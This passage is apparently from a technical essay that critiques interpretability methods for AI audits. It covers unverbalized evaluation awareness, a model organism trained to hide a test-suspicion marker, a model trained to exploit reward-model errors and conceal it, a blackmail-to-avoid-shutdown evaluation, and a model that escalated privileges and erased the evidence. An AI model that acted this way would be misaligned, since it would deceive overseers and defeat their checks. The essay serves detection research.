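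Motive was also hard to determine in a case from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, where Anthropic used an activation oracle. A user had asked for code to disguise test prompts so that a model couldn't tell it was being evaluated. Opus refused, saying in part that this would undermine safety evaluations. The code was meant to improve those evaluations, so the researchers wondered whether the stated reason was a cover story. Features for harmful and deceptive requests were active on the prompt before the reply began, and the oracle described a harmful request that called for refusal.

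Both methods indicate that the model represented the request as harmful. But the request openly involves deceiving a model, so someone could have given the oracle's answer just from reading it. The oracle's output also included malware and backdoor code, which were unrelated to the request. The evidence against a cover story is that no further features for concealment appeared during the reply, but sparse autoencoders are known to miss features.

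### Suspecting a test without saying so

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in ordinary use, and a model that recognises the test may behave better than usual. Researchers normally measure this evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions being tested, but the count can be misleading. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute tests in which the rate at which models identified evaluations when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% for Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for Opus 4.6, while unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

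Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked autoencoder descriptions for signs that the model suspected a test without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, described the activation at each one, and had a language model grade the descriptions. If any of the 50 indicated awareness of a test, they counted the model as aware in that transcript. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%.

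Nobody can observe what the model believes, so there was no correct answer to compare these results with. The researchers instead changed conditions that should make the model more or less suspicious, and checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. They did this in three ways.

**Evaluation and deployment transcripts.** The researchers compared 16 evaluations with real use. Of 50 internal transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, two (4%) were counted as showing evaluation awareness, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers took this 4% rate as an approximate noise floor. Awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never stated any suspicion. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives rates of 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% for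 a test of destructive actions while coding, and under 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

They computed a steering vector from the difference between activations on a prompt that said the model was being tested and on a matched control prompt. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the vector raised measured awareness and subtracting the vector lowered it.

Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within noise.

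### How much the three manipulations establish

The 4% floor is imprecise because it comes from two cases out of 50, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation with a rate just above 5% therefore can't be distinguished from Claude Code use. Rates of 16% and 26% stand out more clearly, especially beside the figure for Claude.ai.

The rates also depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each description has an independent probability $p$ of being graded as aware, the share of transcripts that count as aware is

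$$1-(1-p)^{50}$$

A rate of 4% then requires only 0.08% of descriptions to indicate awareness, and a rate of 26% requires 0.6%. With 500 tokens per transcript, the same probabilities would give rates of 34% and 95%. Real descriptions of one transcript are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the 50-token rule arbitrary and recommend the measure only for comparing evaluations or conditions.

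A more basic problem is that the descriptions may reflect only the wording and format of the text. One description that the grader accepted was "Consistent with swebench task format". A person reading the prompt could recognise that format too, and a model can recognise it without suspecting that it is being tested. Evaluation transcripts are worded differently from real ones, and the realistic rewrites also change the wording, so a decoder that only recovers the text could pass both comparisons. The obvious control is to have a language model read the same transcripts and judge how much each resembles a test.

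Steering is harder to explain in this way because it changes the activations directly, though it may also change the words of the reply. But it adds a signal that the researchers chose. A decoder could describe that signal correctly and still miss the model's own suspicion at its natural strength.

Results on one evaluation suggest that the autoencoder measure misses some cases where the model suspects it is being tested. The evaluation simulates a scenario in which the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It was the only evaluation where the rate of stated suspicion exceeded 5%, and the autoencoder measure was lower than the stated rate. Part of the gap is due to sampling only 50 tokens from a reply several thousand tokens long. However, the descriptions did not mention the suspicion even at tokens next to the model's written statement that it might be in a test.

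Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that other techniques, such as linear probes, may also meet their criteria for detecting unstated awareness. Their steering vector would have made a convenient probe. They could have projected each activation onto it and compared the resulting scores across evaluation and deployment transcripts, and across original and rewritten prompts. They prefer an autoencoder to asking the model afterwards because the model might draw new inferences from the whole transcript, or might lie. These reasons apply at least as strongly to a probe, since it only computes a weighted sum and does not depend on the model's honesty.

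### A model trained to mark suspected tests

Donnelly and colleagues tried to create the missing label by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents. The documents describe a family of models called X100 that put the symbol "§" in an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training discouraged the model from discussing tests or the symbol in its written reasoning. The researchers then used the system prompt to tell the model that it was an X100.

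How often the symbol appears depends strongly on whether the model is told that it is in an evaluation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the symbol appeared in 5.0% of answers under the plain X100 prompt, in 94.3% when the model was also told that this was an evaluation, and in none when it was told that this was not an evaluation.

Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before the model wrote it. They tested ten linear probes, an activation oracle asked whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment, and 22 versions of the Jacobian Lens. The lens shows which words an activation favours, using an average linear approximation of the later layers like the one in the linearised decoder for vision-language models. The best version compared words such as "benchmark" and "graded" with words such as "customer" and "production". All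 the tools were built on the original Qwen model, so none could learn what the symbol meant.

The table gives the AUC of the best version of each method, using activations from just before the model starts to reason.

| Test set | Activation oracle | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.562 | 0.794 | 0.821 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.716 | 0.850 | 0.777 |
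| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with test cues) | 0.702 | 0.512 | 0.657 |
| Triggers (requests with placeholders that hint at a test) | 0.517 | 0.527 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.632 | 0.661 | 0.717 |

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable. The medians are probably too high, because the team picked the best version of each method by its scores on these same test sets. With the oracle's fine-tuning switched off, the best of its 18 versions still reached 0.580, so oracle training added little. The team also tested twelve neutral directions, choosing layers the same way as for the probes. The 95th percentile of the neutral directions' scores was 0.692, higher than the best probe's score.

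BBH inflates the medians further. Its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians are 0.562 for the oracle, 0.527 for the probe and 0.657 for the lens. Whether the oracle or the probe ranks higher depends on this one flawed test set, so the results don't show that either is better.

The probes' low scores don't show that the activations lack the information, because the probes were trained on contrasting prompts or on sentences in which the original Qwen expressed its suspicion, not on the symbol itself. Training a probe to predict the symbol on some prompts and testing it on others would have shown how much information a linear method could recover.

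The labels may also be partly random. In eight runs on the same 200 EvalAwareBench prompts, the symbol appeared in 11.9% of answers on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points between runs. If every prompt had the same 11.9% chance in each run, the standard deviation would be about 2.3 points. Much of the variation in which prompts get the symbol may therefore be random, and no method could predict that part from activations recorded in advance. On BBH the standard deviation was 1.1 points, compared with about 3.4 if every prompt had the same chance, so the symbol there depends mostly on the prompt.

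Donnelly and colleagues built a direction from sixteen pairs of prompts, in which, for example, one prompt was about talking to a real user and the other about talking to an AI evaluator. Steering towards evaluation raised the symbol's rate on WildChat from 14.8% to 37.5%, and steering towards deployment lowered it to 0.9%. Used as a probe on the same conversations, the direction had an AUC of 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. The steering used six layers and the probe only one, but the result still suggests a problem with using steering as evidence, because a direction can change a behaviour without predicting when it occurs naturally. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's steering result.

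The experiment did not include an autoencoder, and its label covers only one kind of suspicion. The symbol tends to appear on questions that resemble exam questions, and hardly ever in simulated workplace scenarios like the blackmail test. There the rate was 0.2%, and only 0.4% with an explicit statement in the prompt that this was an evaluation.

### Finding a hidden objective without the training data

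Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran an audit whose answer they knew. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Its training data included invented documents about an Oxford study listing 52 such errors, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them and conceal this.

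The auditor was an automated agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did not know about this test. Depending on the run, it could talk to the target, read autoencoder descriptions, inspect sparse-autoencoder features or search the training data. It succeeded if its report established that the target knew it was exploiting documented errors in reward models.

Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents won 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it. In a typical win, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe and found the behaviour described as a known reward-model bias. Sparse-autoencoder features pointed to individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not to the idea that linked them.

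The autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of individual quirks that agents found. An agent can discover a quirk by talking to the target, so the autoencoder helped more with explaining why the quirks belonged together. It also gave no benefit when agents could search only the pretraining documents, because they found the Oxford study almost immediately by searching for reward models.

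This is good evidence that descriptions can supply a hypothesis the agent would otherwise have missed, but weaker evidence that the hypothesis came from the activations. The autoencoder began as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained the Oxford study, even though its training used only generic text. The describing model might have drawn the study from its own weights when given an activation about chocolate in a recipe, much as decoders trained on facts about invented people produced those facts from theirs. A useful control would be to apply the same autoencoder to an ordinary Haiku 3.5 writing the same recipe. If the descriptions still mentioned reward-model biases, the target's activations would not be needed to explain why.

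The source of a correct lead hardly matters to the auditor, but it does matter for other audits. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* points out that training an autoencoder for every fine-tuned copy of a model may cost more than the audit. An autoencoder trained on the original model would have no information about what the copy had learned.

The same doubt applies to an oracle result in the Opus 4.6 system card. Given activations from a prompt linked to a fictional scenario in a published paper, the oracle mentioned the "Jones Food Company" and December 2024, the month the paper came out, although the model's reply mentioned neither. An oracle fine-tuned from the same model would probably know the paper too.

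The researchers also had earlier work to guide their choice of layer. They trained the autoencoder just below the middle of the network, where that work had located a feature for reward-model bias. The text from an autoencoder two thirds of the way up mentioned specific biases but never the wider idea. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have to try several layers.

### Reading for hypotheses and probing for confirmation

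Researchers read a text decoder's descriptions to learn what might be going on in the model, so a description is useful if it includes the true explanation, even when most of its other suggestions are wrong. A probe tests only whether one stated attribute separates cases the researcher has labelled. The researcher has to supply the attribute, but can measure the probe's error rate. High accuracy at one task is therefore weak evidence that a tool is useful for the other.

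In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome*, Sood tested text decoders and linear probes on the same activations. Sood asked a Qwen and a Gemma model survey questions with and without some pressure, such as a claim that most people had chosen option C. A trial counted as swayed if the model changed its answer to the suggested option. Comparing the two answers gives a label for influence, which can't be seen in a single reply.

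A word-based classifier could recover the model's answer from the autoencoder descriptions with an AUC of at least 0.98 on the survey questions. It could also recover the direction of the pressure (0.81 or better where Sood could measure it). But it could barely detect whether the pressure had changed the answer. For claims about what most people chose, it scored 0.577 on the descriptions of Qwen's activations, no better than the answer alone at 0.579, while a linear probe scored 0.859. For a stated personal opinion, the gap between the classifier and the probe was much smaller, 0.601 against 0.683.

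Sood notes that the comparison doesn't show whether the probe or the autoencoder makes the better monitor, because only the probe had labels. A word-based classifier may also miss things a careful reader would notice. Still, the two tools complement each other here, because a reader of the descriptions would learn that the model was under social pressure and might suspect that it gave in, and a probe could then test this on new questions.

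In Anthropic's audits, this second step is often missing for the most worrying claims. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how an early version of Claude Mythos Preview exploited a system to gain extra privileges and then removed the evidence. Descriptions of its activations presented the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. That is plausible, but someone reading the transcript might say the same. A probe for intent to conceal would need examples of innocent clean-ups with similar transcripts.

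Researchers also need to account for the number of hypotheses when they confirm an explanation, just as they need to treat a probe's positive result with more care when the attribute is rare. If only one of 20 suggested explanations is true, a probe that confirms 80% of true explanations and 5% of false ones will on average confirm more false ones than true ones. The published case studies describe leads that worked but don't report how many others researchers followed up and dropped, so we can't calculate how often a confirmed explanation in Anthropic's audits is true.

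*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* introduces tests designed to resemble auditing tasks, to measure how much the descriptions help. A fair test of reading and probing together would give several teams the same models to audit. Some models would have a hidden problem known only to the organisers, and others would have none. Every team could label data and fit probes within the same budget, but they would get their hypotheses from different sources:

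- a standard list of concerns, such as deception and evaluation awareness
- a language model that reads the transcripts
- the transcripts together with autoencoder descriptions
- the transcripts together with descriptions of activations from unrelated conversations

The main result would be the share of hidden problems that each team named and confirmed on new transcripts. The organisers would also count false confirmations, including any on the models with no hidden problem, and the hours and computing time spent on each correct finding. The difference between the third team's results and the second's would measure how much the descriptions add to reading the text. If the fourth team did as well as the third, the descriptions would be useful only for giving the auditor ideas to test, and a source of ideas that takes much less time and computing would be enough.
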